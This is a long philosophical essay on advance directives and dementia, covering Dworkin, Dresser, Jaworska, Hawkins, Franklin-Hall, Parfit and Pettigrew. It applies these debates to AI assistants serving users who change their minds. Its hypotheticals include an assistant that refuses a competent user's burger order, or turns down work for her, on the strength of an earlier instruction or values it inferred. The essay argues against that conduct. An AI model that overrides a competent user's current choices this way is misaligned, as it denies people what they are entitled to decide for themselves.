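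Vogelstein imagines a case in which an earlier desire disappears and no new one replaces it. On Monday, Jim buys a car and arranges to have it painted blue, a colour that to him stands for all that is good and holy. On Tuesday, a rare illness leaves him permanently colour-blind and destroys his concept of colour. That night, while Jim is incapacitated in hospital, the dealer phones his wife, Anne, to confirm the paint job. Jim no longer has any desire about the colour and never will again. Vogelstein expects most people to agree that Anne wouldn't violate Jim's autonomy by choosing another colour, and he sees no relevant difference between Jim and Jane.

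But Dworkin could agree about Jim too. Jim chose blue expecting to keep valuing it and never considered what should happen if he lost the idea of blue altogether, so he made no decision about his present circumstances. Vogelstein also considers a version in which Jim foresees the illness and clearly asks for a blue car even if he no longer wants one by then. Vogelstein allows that people may be as divided over this version as they are over Jane, in which case the example doesn't help either side much.

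He adds that whether a former desire counts shouldn't depend on what the desire was for. That seems right about desires, but Dworkin is asking what the person decided, and a decision doesn't cover every situation. For example, someone who asks a neighbour to water the garden has not decided what the neighbour should do in a flood.

Vogelstein also suspects that we are biased in favour of directives because we want people to follow our own. Dworkin would see that concern as part of the reason for a right to have directives followed, since people who care about the shape of their lives will care how others treat them after they lose capacity. Calling this concern a bias comes close to assuming that the right doesn't exist.

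Vogelstein's reply to the case of the deranged Jehovah's Witness is more successful. He argues that the Witness never lost his objection to transfusions, just as people don't lose their desires when they fall asleep. If derangement had destroyed the conviction, it would be a mystery how he got exactly the same one back when he recovered. Withholding the blood therefore honours a desire he still has. Vogelstein would give him the blood if the conviction really had vanished and was going to return by magic.

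Carter agrees with Dworkin about the Witness, but for a different reason. Carter considers the plea inauthentic because the Witness would reject it on reflection once his delirium had passed, unless he had already begun to question his faith. But Carter would treat Margo. Her dementia is permanent, so there is no point in asking what she would think without it, and her steady contentment is evidence that she wants to go on living.

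Three philosophers would refuse the deranged Witness's request, but two of them for reasons that don't support leaving someone like Margo untreated. The case is good evidence that a passing lapse shouldn't cancel a decision. To show that a decision can keep its authority after the permanent loss of everything that motivated it, Dworkin has only the integrity view itself. Vogelstein gives former desires some moral weight, out of respect for persons, but not enough to justify letting a happy and otherwise healthy woman die.

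### Does any autonomy survive severe dementia?

Dworkin's conclusion about Margo also depends on her having no autonomy left to respect. Gillett (2018), in *Advance decisions in dementia*, argues that autonomy may be valuable for different reasons in different patients, and that people with dementia may have some right to it now. The journal article summarised there, which has the same title, bases this right on the "sense of liberty" that autonomy provides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seana Shiffrin similarly thinks that a key point of autonomy is exercising one's will, so anyone who can still control their experiences through their own choices has something worth protecting.

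A defender of Dworkin can grant that this matters and still hold that choices expressing a person's values matter far more than bare preferences do. Margo may also have made no choice about antibiotics, though she decides when to paint and her carers should surely let her. Shiffrin's argument is therefore strongest when a patient actively asks for treatment, a situation in which Dworkin himself found the consequences of his view austere.

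Another dispute concerns how people come to want new things. Karin Jongsma argues that the values people with dementia still express shouldn't take priority over their earlier ones, because the disease caused the change. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may choose to care about something else, but a person with dementia forgets what they cared about. Sergeant (2024) replies in *The problem of value change* that people don't choose most of their values. They get them from parents, schooling and the people they happen to meet, and we respect those values because people affirm them as their own.

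Sergeant's example is Carl, a teacher who nursed his grandmother through dementia. He tells his doctor that he doesn't want life-extending care if he ever stops recognising his family. Then a car crash wipes out his memory of his grandmother's illness. When the doctor reminds him of his earlier wishes, he no longer thinks that recognising his family should matter. Carl didn't choose to forget, but it seems clear that the doctor should respect what he wants now.

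This is a good answer to Jongsma, but it doesn't answer Dworkin, who would also let Carl change his mind, since Carl can still make his own decisions. Sergeant then imagines that Carl develops Alzheimer's disease instead and comes to enjoy a simpler life, listening to the birds and reading the newspaper. Sergeant and Dworkin do disagree about this case, and much depends on whether Carl still has values or only likings. Agnieszka Jaworska's work on that question has been influential. The crash version is more useful for thinking about assistants, because competent users often drift into new preferences without choosing to, and an assistant can't dismiss a preference just because the user didn't choose it. If the assistant caused the drift, that is a separate problem.

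Carter objects to the integrity view itself. At 18, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music. Years later, Carter had lost that ambition after some reflection and after realizing how bad the band was. If integrity means sticking to one story about one's life, hardly anyone achieves it, and trying to may be unhealthy. If integrity allows the story to change, it seems to allow the changes that come with dementia too.

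Dworkin can reply that he wants to protect the capacity to direct a life, whether or not the life turns out to be coherent. Carter used that capacity when he gave up music after thinking about it, whereas Margo did not reconsider her directive and decide against it. But the objection does count against the cruder idea that a decision deserves respect because it fits the rest of someone's life.

*Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* proposes considering both a patient's earlier autonomy and whatever autonomy remains, and treating past decisions as informative, not prescriptive. Carers might find this compromise easier to accept than Dworkin's conclusion, but it gives up what he was defending, because past decisions would no longer bind other people.

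### Alice's dinner and Lena's projects

None of these arguments implies that an earlier decision keeps its authority over a competent person who has changed her mind. Dworkin explicitly rules this out, and Vogelstein counts only current desires.

Unlike most people with dementia, Alice meets the requirement of having actually made an earlier decision about the situation she is now in, because her instruction in Carroll and colleagues' story covers any future request. But she is competent and has now cancelled the instruction, so precedent autonomy gives her earlier self no authority over tonight's order. This holds even if she is being weak-willed, or if the assistant is 95% sure that she will regret the meal. The doctors were just as sure that the competent Witness would be appalled the next day. The stakes were far higher for him, whether or not they gave him blood, but Dworkin deferred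 to him because he was still in charge of his own life, as Alice is of hers.

Her instruction still applies where she hasn't cancelled it. Suppose the assistant puts together her weekly grocery order before she changes her mind, and she says nothing about crisps. It should leave them out, because she has made no new decision and presumably still wants what she asked for. If she later makes an exception for one evening, the instruction applies again the next day. The assistant can also remind her of it before placing an order, as long as it then does what she says.

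The deranged Witness becomes relevant if Alice temporarily loses the capacity to make decisions. Suppose she is heavily sedated after an operation and tells the assistant to cancel the diet her surgeon prescribed, which she had agreed to follow. The assistant then has a good reason to keep to her earlier decision until she recovers. But it would need better evidence of her incapacity than a strange message, and it should probably call someone who can check on her.

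Lena has made no decision for the assistant to follow, because she has never considered what should happen to long projects if she comes to want to leave. The assistant might argue, as the family did about the man who loved physical activity, that turning them down fits everything it knows about her, but that argument is weaker here because Lena can still decide for herself and he could not. A 99% forecast would be stronger evidence of what Lena will want, and perhaps of what would be good for her, but she is competent and would still be entitled to decide against her own interests.

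She could easily give the assistant a decision, though. In January she might say, "If I start applying for other jobs, turn down anything longer than three months." The assistant could follow that instruction once she began applying, unless she had since changed her mind.

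## Do a person's deepest values outrank what they enjoy now?

Precedent autonomy only helps people who made a decision. Dworkin's second argument about dementia can also apply to people who never did, because it starts from what they valued. It rests on beneficence, the duty to do what is good for someone, and he concludes that what a person valued is a better guide to her good than what she enjoys now. A company could make far more use of this argument than of the first if its assistant has watched a user for years without receiving an instruction.

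### Two kinds of interest

People have experiential interests in how their lives feel while they live them. They play golf or watch television because they like it. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, quotes Dworkin's remark that people who don't share his tastes "are not making a mistake".

Critical interests are interests in what a person thinks makes their life as a whole good, such as a parent's interest in their child doing well. A father with this interest thinks his life would be worse if his daughter came to harm, or if he stopped caring about her. People who play golf for enjoyment don't usually think their lives would be worse if they stopped caring about golf.

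Unlike enjoyment, a person's values can be served without the person noticing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, there is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she loved as a child if she would get no pleasure from them now. But if a sailor cared about preserving his beautiful wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even when he is dead.

According to Franklin-Hall (2024) in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Dworkin holds that something is good for you only if it is really worthwhile and you also see its worth. A man who cares only about achievement might have had a better life if he had valued his family more, but because he doesn't, spending more time with them would add little to his life.

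### Why Dworkin would let Margo die

Dworkin imagines that Margo, a contented painter with Alzheimer's disease, had refused life-saving treatment in advance. *The Importance of Being Important* (1995) notes that he also considers a harsher version, in which she asked to be killed quickly and painlessly once the disease took hold. Even the milder version poses a hard choice if she catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

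Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, sets out the steps that lead Dworkin to say that it would be best for such a patient to die:

1. The directive expresses a critical interest, in not having her life end in dementia.
2. The patient can no longer form critical interests, because she has lost the sense of having a whole life to judge. All her new interests are experiential.
3. Satisfying an interest can be good for someone who doesn't notice it, or doesn't welcome it.
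4. Her old critical interest therefore still counts, although she no longer holds it.
5. Critical interests matter more than experiential ones.

Hawkins tests the argument on her own example, a patient named Rupina. Rupina signed her directive because she disliked the thought of spending the last phase of her life with dementia, not to avoid misery. She knew that some people with dementia are happy. She now has dementia, enjoys her life and tells her carers that she is afraid of dying. Dworkin would give her fear some weight, but not enough to outweigh the interest behind her directive.

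The fourth and fifth steps rest on Dworkin's view that we should judge a life as a whole, much as we might worry that a bad last scene would spoil a play. This view doesn't always favour death. If a woman has fought against hopeless odds all her life, he thinks it may be better for her to go on fighting even when she is unconscious. Her relatives can judge this from her character, even if she left no instructions.

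The view can also reach well beyond medicine. In his 1986 paper, Dworkin describes a patient with dementia who wants care that would make him a serious burden to his family. Dworkin asks whether refusing this man the care would be in his own interests, if people lead better lives when they are not a burden. He doesn't answer, but it is worrying that his distinction allows the answer to be yes. People could then justify a decision that mostly helps the relatives as being for the patient's own good.

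### Dresser and the patient in the room

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has argued against this way of treating patients since the 1980s. One of her objections, which Carter reports, is that many people take life one day at a time and have no clear line between their projects and their pleasures. For example, a man who goes fishing with his son every Sunday might call it a hobby or the most important thing he does, depending on who asks.

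Dworkin can fairly reply to the first half of this objection that his argument doesn't need everyone to have a life plan. If someone never had convictions about how her life should go, she has no earlier critical interests that could conflict with her present pleasures, and her carers can make her comfortable. The fuzzy line between the two kinds of interest is a bigger problem for him, because his fifth step gives one kind priority over the other, and often the person herself couldn't say which kind a given wish expresses.

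Dresser also thinks that people write directives without knowing enough. Before her illness, Margo could not have known how living with dementia would feel or which treatments would be available. Hawkins designed Rupina's case to avoid this objection, and it does, because Rupina allowed for the possibility that she would be happy. Readers can seldom tell from a real directive whether it rests on a conviction or a forecast, and even Franklin-Hall, who thinks former values can matter, would discount a judgment that depended on a mistaken forecast.

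Written reasons help others decide whether to follow a person's earlier choice. Carter imagines that Margo has refused resuscitation because she did not want to live with dementia for longer than necessary and because she did not want a violent procedure that was unlikely to work on a frail body. Her contentment is good evidence against the first reason but doesn't affect the second, so Carter would still follow the refusal.

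Dresser disagrees with Dworkin most deeply about whose interests these are. In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, she holds that what is good for patients depends on their current capacities. In a passage Franklin-Hall quotes, she calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she draws a more cautious practical conclusion, that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

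In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) adds that society has moral and legal duties to safeguard the interests of people with disabilities, and that these duties support limits on directives. This is a useful reminder that Margo is a disabled woman who needs protection, as well as someone living out the end of her life story. But it doesn't by itself answer Dworkin, who thinks that following the directive is how to safeguard her interests.

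### Can a decision now do anything for the past?

A surrogate can only affect what happens from now on. If Margo once wanted something and didn't get it, nobody can go back and give it to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to Dresser, who concludes that there is no point in serving interests the patient no longer has.

Dworkin answers the objection with the example of the sailor's boat, and his answer seems right for the cases it covers. The sailor formed his wish years ago, but the boat still exists and someone can varnish it now. The objection holds for old experiential interests, like the dolls, and Dworkin never said otherwise.

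But the boat is an easy case, because the sailor is dead and wants nothing that conflicts with it. Margo, however, wants to go on painting. To test how much past interests count against those of a living person, Hawkins imagines a charity worker who must give a sum of money to one of two strangers. Both would benefit equally, and neither has a better claim. If one of them were dead, and the money would go towards something he had wanted, Hawkins thinks it would be preposterous to treat the claims as equal, even if we grant that he would benefit just as much.

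She aims this at people who treat the earlier and later Margo as rival parties. Dworkin isn't one of them, because he thinks both interests belong to one woman. But he still has to show that the older interest matters more, and he merely asserts this in the fifth step. Franklin-Hall, citing Seana Shiffrin, points out that critical interests can't always take priority, because a tiny improvement in how well someone's life fits her ideals is not worth weeks of agony.

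The comparison also counts against Dworkin in Margo's case. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues in her Stanford Encyclopedia entry that a period of senility at the end can do only so much damage to an otherwise successful life. The patient's survival, by contrast, is about as vital as an interest can be, and she can still care about it. So even if we accept Dworkin's first four steps, we can reasonably give Margo the antibiotics.

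### Do the old interests survive the illness?

Other critics deny that patients still have an earlier interest to weigh against what they enjoy now. Hershenov (2016) rejects Dworkin's claim that patients retain the interest in dying they formed while autonomous, and bases their worth on the kind of being they are. After enough brain damage, nothing in the patient corresponds to the old conviction, and it is fair to ask in what sense it is still hers.

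Hawkins gives the most careful argument for this conclusion. She proposes a "nonalienness principle": something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. Under this principle, a child who hates broccoli can still benefit from eating it, because it keeps her healthy enough to turn cartwheels, which she loves. It can also be bad for a man if his friends mock him behind his back, because he would mind if he knew.

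Rupina is different from the mocked man. If she were told that the doctors were going to let her die, she would be frightened. She wouldn't respond to the plan with any pleasure or approval, so by the principle it isn't good for her. Dworkin might say that it is good for her life as a whole, without being good for her at any particular moment. Hawkins finds the idea of a benefit that comes at no particular time very odd. Careers, friendships and even successful cakes benefit people at identifiable times, and she sees no reason to treat the shape of a life differently.

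Her argument concerns only what is good for Rupina, not whether the directive has authority as a decision. It also applies to competent people. Hawkins describes Fariya, who longed for years to publish her poems and then became an ambitious critic in a circle that doesn't take published writers seriously as critics. A friend who secretly published her poems would now harm her, however much she once wanted it.

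Franklin-Hall defends old interests with a story about Jay, who abandoned his family and later wrote his daughter a long apology. She calls to forgive him, but he is so ill that he lets the call go to voicemail, and hearing the message only annoys him. He dies without recovering. By Hawkins's principle, her forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks it did him good, because his irritation didn't reflect what he really cared about.

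Jay's case gives Dworkin little support, because Jay's mood would have passed. Another of Franklin-Hall's examples supports him better. Someone spitefully destroys the manuscript of a man's last book after dementia has left him unable to remember it or care about it. This does seem to harm the author, even though he wouldn't care if anyone told him. If so, some critical interests outlast the capacity to care about them, and Hawkins's principle is too strict. But the author would lose nothing if the manuscript were saved, whereas Margo would lose her life if her old interest were satisfied.

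### Jaworska on people who still value things

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but disputes the second step, that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests. She thinks a person can value something without having a view of their whole life. Carter lists three features that she thinks distinguish valuing something from merely wanting it. People who value a thing believe they are right to value it, their sense of their own worth is tied to it, and it matters to them apart from any experience it gives them.

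Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease meet this description. A woman may still believe that helping others is good, but her short-term memory is too poor for her to work out whom to help or how. Dworkin would say that she has lost her autonomy, because she can't run her life by her own convictions. Jaworska separates two abilities that he combines, having values and acting on them, and thinks that having values matters more. In her view, the surrogate's job is to help the woman act on her values. The woman's carers could, for instance, ask her to lay the table for the others each evening.

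Jaworska's view tends to keep contented people alive, and it would be easy to agree with her for that reason alone. But in one of her own cases, which Franklin-Hall retells, her view could support letting the patient die. Mr O'Connor was a deeply religious man who thought it wrong to withhold life-saving treatment for any reason. Alzheimer's disease gradually wore away most of his beliefs, and now, grieving for his wife, he says he is ready to die. Anyone who thinks present values should prevail has to take that seriously, even though his earlier values would require continued treatment.

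Carter suggests Dworkin could respond that only genuine values count, and that dementia produces counterfeit ones, as a strong hallucinogen might. Nobody would want to be held to what they said on such a drug. But the drug wears off, and the person can then disown what he said, whereas Mr O'Connor's outlook is permanent. Dworkin would have to add that values are genuine only if they belong to a coherent view of a whole life, and many competent people have no such view.

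So Jaworska has the stronger argument about patients who still value things, but it is less clear that Margo does. Enjoying painting every day doesn't show that she thinks painting is worthwhile. If she has only enjoyments left, the better argument for treating her is the one based on how much is at stake in her survival.

### Which attitudes are really hers?

Dworkin and Jaworska both assume that, at any given time, either the patient's present outlook or her former one has sole authority over what is good for her. Franklin-Hall shows that this assumption can have strange results. Ms Bell used to care a great deal about keeping certain heirlooms in the family. Now she has dementia and takes real joy in giving them to neighbours and friends. Suppose she does this at 85, and at 88 she can no longer care about anything.

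| View | Is it good for her to keep the heirlooms in the family at 85? | And at 88? |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Yes, if she has lost her sense of her life as a whole | Yes |
| Jaworska (in later work, where the test is whether she can still care about things) | No | Yes |
| Hawkins | No, because she doesn't respond to it | No, for the same reason |
| Franklin-Hall | It counts, alongside her joy in giving | It still counts |

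Jaworska's answer is different at the two ages. On her view, an interest that had vanished comes back only because Ms Bell has stopped caring about other, unrelated things. Dworkin avoids this result, but only by ignoring what giving means to Ms Bell at 85.

Franklin-Hall would instead take each value separately and ask whether the patient is answerable for having dropped it. She is answerable if she could still understand why it once mattered to her, so that it would make sense to ask why she had changed her mind. Her present view then replaces the old one. If the illness has destroyed her grasp of the old value, she never revised it, and it still counts for something, as do her present concerns. Franklin-Hall contrasts such patients with Don, a contented husband and father who once meant to stay a bachelor for life. Don finds his old attitude alien, but he can see what was attractive about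 it, so it no longer counts.

Franklin-Hall and Carter each offer carers a thought experiment for working out what a patient would authentically want, and the two can give opposite answers. Franklin-Hall asks carers to imagine the patient as she was just before her illness, looking at her present self with sympathy and knowing that she will soon be in that position. Carter asks them to start with Margo as she is now and add only the power to reflect. The earlier Margo might still be appalled by the painting and the shuffled novel, but Carter thinks the present Margo would disown the directive if she could reflect on it.

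Carter concedes that if Margo could reflect, she might start worrying about the shape of her life again, but sets this possibility aside because she will never have that ability. This is a bit too convenient, since the exercise is to imagine that she does. Franklin-Hall's version has the opposite bias, as he partly admits, because the earlier self does the judging. Walsh (2020), in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, thinks that dementia is itself a transformative experience and that the preferences it leads to are legitimate. Franklin-Hall agrees that carers must allow for what the patient has learned by living with dementia, but he thinks they can sometimes distinguish that learning from loss.

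His approach seems the most sensible of these for small matters like the heirlooms, where a family can often respect both sets of values, perhaps by keeping the clock and letting Ms Bell give away the spoons. But it offers no way to weigh the two sets when the family can't respect both, and he deliberately leaves life-and-death cases unsettled.

### Values inferred from a user's behaviour

Suppose Alice had never told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food. The assistant has only three years of records, which show a gym membership, searches about cholesterol, and a salad most lunchtimes. It infers that health is one of her deepest values. Tonight she asks for a burger. The assistant could class the burger as an experiential interest and health as a critical one, then follow Dworkin's ranking and order her a salad.

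This would be wrong even if the inference were right. Dworkin relies on a person's former values only when they have lost the capacity to form new ones, and Alice hasn't. Franklin-Hall holds that people who let an ideal fade without thinking about it are still answerable for the change, as long as they could have thought about it. If Alice has drifted away from healthy living, her present outlook is the one that counts.

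The inference then adds difficulties that Margo's doctors don't have. They have her signature on a document. Alice's assistant has to get at least four things right:

- **That she values health at all.** The café downstairs may sell only salads, the gym may be where she sees a friend, and the searches may have been for her father. Records also mislead in the other direction, since a smoker who wishes he didn't smoke buys cigarettes every day. Jaworska's marks of valuing, such as whether Alice would feel ashamed of neglecting her health, don't appear in a list of purchases.
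- **That the value runs deep.** Franklin-Hall warns that people can hold grand but idle notions about the good life, to which they have given less thought than to their everyday concerns. A list of New Year's resolutions may be full of them.
- **That it applies tonight.** Alice may care about her health over the years and think, quite correctly, that one burger makes no difference.
- **That her present wish is only about pleasure.** She may be ordering for herself and a brother she hasn't seen since last winter, in which case the burger serves a critical interest too.

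If the assistant has an 80% chance of being right on each of four points, and the errors are independent, it will be right on all four only about 41% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how an inference can seem well supported at every step and still be more likely wrong than right.

Such a mistake would also be hard to correct. Relatives can read a directive and argue about what it means, but an inferred value may exist only in the assistant's model of Alice. If she protests that she doesn't care that much about salad, the assistant could treat the protest as another passing wish that conflicts with a deep value, and then nothing she said would count against the inference. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built leaned towards socially desirable answers, so an assistant's picture of someone's deepest values could also easily give too much weight to exercise and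 too little to television.

Inferred values are more useful for making suggestions. Hawkins describes a patient who has forgotten that she used to teach music and so never looks for a piano. If someone sits her at one, she may find playing deeply satisfying. Her old love of music is a good reason to try it, though it doesn't make playing good for her now. If Lena's assistant notices that she stopped playing two years ago, it could mention a practice room near her office. If she isn't interested, the guess was wrong and she has lost a few seconds.

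The records could also help if Alice one day lost the capacity to decide for herself. Someone would then have to work out what is good for her, and years of evidence of what she cared about would be useful, as Dworkin allows. Her family would need to see that evidence as well as the assistant's conclusion, because they might be the only people who remember that she was searching about cholesterol for her father.

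## How should selves with different values be weighed?

Both of Dworkin's arguments assume that a patient with dementia is still the person who signed the directive. But some philosophers argue that if the illness changes a patient's mind drastically enough, she becomes a different person, and the directive has no more authority over her than a stranger's would.

### Is the later self someone else?

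The objection relies on the view that psychological links, such as memories and intentions, make someone the same person over time. Much of this debate uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's (1973) distinction between connectedness and continuity. Two times in a life are "connected" if direct links hold between them, such as the link between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. They are "continuous" if a chain of such links joins them. A woman of 70 may remember nothing of a certain day when she was 20, so memory doesn't connect her to it. But if on every day since then she remembered the day before, there is continuity of memory. Connectedness can be strong or weak and usually weakens over the years, while continuity, as Parfit defines it, has no degrees.

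If dementia has produced a new individual, much depends on whether she still has the mental capacities of a person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If she does, following the advance directive would violate her rights by letting one person take over another's affairs. If she doesn't, the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think the person who signed it keeps "something like a property right" over her, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. But this comparison is weakest for contented patients, the ones people argue about, because they can still enjoy their lives, unlike a corpse.

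The usual reply is that identity survives the illness. David DeGrazia points out that a patient could lose the capacities of a person and still be the same individual, if human beings are basically something simpler, such as conscious minds. Families and courts already treat her as the same individual. They still regard her daughter as her daughter, and her heirs haven't inherited her house, as they should have if she had ceased to exist.

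Jeff McMahan keeps part of the objection without claiming that anyone has ceased to exist. He thinks people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as their psychological ties to those earlier and later selves weaken. A person's "time-relative interest" in a future event is the stake she has in it at a given time, which is smaller the weaker her ties to the self it will happen to. After severe dementia the ties are very weak, so the earlier and later selves have little self-interested reason to care about each other, and a conflict between them is more like a conflict between two separate beings.

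McMahan sides with the earlier self over the patient in the nursing home, because the earlier self's interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, objects that this is inconsistent, because the weak ties between the two selves that make the life as a whole matter less should also weaken the directive. Ott seems right, at least about someone like Margo. McMahan's verdict also relies on the doubtful claim that a patient with severe dementia has no strong interest in staying alive.

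None of this gives an assistant a reason to treat a competent user as a new person. Alice kept almost all her memories, plans and habits between giving her instruction and ordering fast food. But connectedness comes in degrees, and one of Parfit's examples suggests that a change in values alone can matter.

### The Russian and his wife

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. Because he fears his ideals will fade, he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". Years later his ideals have faded, and he tells her he releases her from the promise. She thinks he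 can't, because the man she made it to no longer exists.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) compares the husband to a son who tries to release his father from a promise made to his mother. The socialist and the landowner may strictly be the same person, but on Parfit's view they share too little of what matters for the landowner to cancel a promise made to the socialist.

In medicine, critics use the distance between earlier and later selves to take authority away from an old instruction, while Parfit uses it to protect an old instruction from being cancelled. The same premise can't easily support both conclusions. If the older Russian is in effect another man, the land was his to inherit, and the young socialist gave away someone else's property. If he is the same man, it is hard to see why he can't release his wife from her promise.

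Suppose Alice's assistant refused her the burger because it had made its commitment to an earlier Alice, and tonight's Alice can't release it. That reasoning treats her as two people, but if she is two people, the earlier one had no right to decide what the later one eats. The Russian's case seems persuasive partly because he foresaw the change and asked for protection against it, and partly because the peasants stand to lose their land, and neither reason depends on his having become someone else.

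### Competent people whose values change

Ordinary lives contain large changes too. L. A. Paul defines two main kinds of transformative experience, and Friedman (2015) quotes her definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she couldn't have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it substantially changes her point of view, for example by revising her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

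Suppose Lena is thinking of retraining as a nurse. She can read about night shifts, but she can't know beforehand what sitting with a dying patient will be like for her, and the work may change what she wants from a job. Pettigrew cites research on police recruits, who tend to come to value conformity more. The job itself seems to cause much of this change, rather than just attracting people whose values were already shifting in that direction. So Lena can't choose just by checking which life suits her values, because her values partly depend on which life she picks.

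According to Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that living authentically partly involves discovering what it is like to make a choice and live with the preferences that follow, even if one ends up worse off. Lena might find that a good reason to try nursing, but it is much less useful to her assistant, which can't make that discovery for her.

Before weighing Lena's selves, the assistant should check that they disagree. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who prefers a rollercoaster at 20 and a steam train at 90. This person may have wanted physical pleasure at both ages, and only their body has changed. Lena may likewise have always wanted work that teaches her something, and a reorganisation in February may take that away. In that case past, present and future Lena agree, and the forecast that she will want to leave reflects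 a change in her company rather than in her values. The assistant then only needs to tell her about the reorganisation.

Pettigrew doubts that all changes are like this. He had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, and he couldn't identify a deeper preference that would explain both not wanting to be a parent now and being glad to be one later. Asking which preferences one would prefer to have doesn't help much, because that preference may change too. He currently prefers his child-free values, but as a parent he would probably prefer a parent's values.

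### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a kind of group whose members are their past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of the whole group. For each way that life might go, it takes the value that every self in that life places on it, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds up the results:

G(o) = w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o) + … + wₙUₙ(o)

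Here o is an outcome, U₁(o) is how much the first self values it, w₁ is that self's weight, and the weights sum to 1. If the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the present self averages over the possible outcomes using its own probabilities. Pettigrew sees no need to combine the selves' beliefs, because the present self's beliefs already reflect its evidence. But being better informed doesn't entitle the present self to ignore what the other selves value.

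With invented numbers for Lena, the sum looks like this:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Leaving | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

With the first set of weights, staying scores (0.2 × 10) + (0.6 × 6) + (0.2 × 0) = 5.6. Moving a fifth of the total weight from the present self to the future self makes the other option win by the same margin, though nothing about Lena has changed between the last two columns. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the options tie at 5. An assistant that knew all her values at every age would still need someone to supply the weights before it had an answer.

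The table also leaves out the uncertainty in the forecast. Suppose there is an 80% chance that future Lena has the values shown and a 20% chance that she feels as she does now. On average, future Lena values staying at 1.2 and leaving at 8.8. With the weights in the last column, leaving still scores higher, but only by 5.12 to 4.88. An assistant that ignored this uncertainty would present a near tie as a clear preference.

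A more awkward problem is that the sum assumes a 10 from future Lena means as much as a 10 from past Lena. If future Lena uses the scale more generously and her numbers should be 0 and 5, staying wins by 4.4 to 3.6 with the same weights, even though she still prefers leaving. Pettigrew discusses several ways to put different selves on a common scale, but the assistant can't tell from Lena's messages and calendar which one to use.

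### Who may set the weights?

Pettigrew finds few rational requirements on how to weigh these selves, and those he accepts are closer to moral ones. The present self should normally give every other self some weight, but it may give less to selves whose values seem alien and none to those whose values it finds morally abhorrent. It may owe more to future selves whom the decision will affect especially strongly, and to a past self whose sacrifice it now benefits from. If Lena gave up two years of evenings to qualify for her job, her past self's values might deserve extra weight, although the philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago.

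Giving a user's past, present and future selves equal weight might seem fair to a company, but it rewards the user for acquiring whatever values fit the life on offer. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she values at 6 and always will, or a police officer, which her past and present selves value at 2 but her future self would value at 18. With equal weights, police work averages about 7.3 and conservation 6. On these numbers, she should join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight. Pettigrew thinks equal weights make it too easy to sell out, and in an oppressive society they could even favour learning to like the oppression over reducing it.

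On his view, the present self sets the weights. He compares it to someone choosing for a family, who may have to consider every relative but needn't use the weights each of them would have chosen. One could object that this puts an interested party in charge. At 25, Lena might give her 70-year-old self almost no weight. But even if she is wrong to do so, it doesn't follow that her assistant may correct her, because a moral duty to her future self doesn't give anyone else the power to enforce it.

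Perhaps the assistant could work out the weights the user already gives her different selves. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, asks how a government could do this before nudging people, or presenting their options in a way that steers their choice. He suggests using what they and others say and do. Someone who says he doesn't recognise himself in the parent he would become probably gives that parent little weight.

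Choices are harder to interpret, because the same choice can have several explanations. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a worker pays £140 a month into a pension when she has £200 available. She may care little about her retired self, or she may expect to inherit a house or need the £60 for rent. Pettigrew also accepts that many people have never set weights for their different selves. If she hasn't, the assistant has no weight to discover, and by choosing one it would make the decision for her, however good its forecasts are.

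Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, similarly find it unclear what alignment with one person means once that person's preferences change. They would align a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant rather than the user's preferences. This shifts attention from how to weigh the user's selves to the assistant's role, though people would still have to agree on the ideal. A good human secretary who suspected that her boss was about to change careers would ask him before turning down work, rather than assign weights to his selves.

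### Can a better-informed Lena break the tie?

When past, present and predicted Lena disagree, one option is to ask what an ideal Lena, who knows all the facts and reasons well, would want. A 2013 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author called crazy88, traces this idea to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874, Sidgwick considered the view that a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do.

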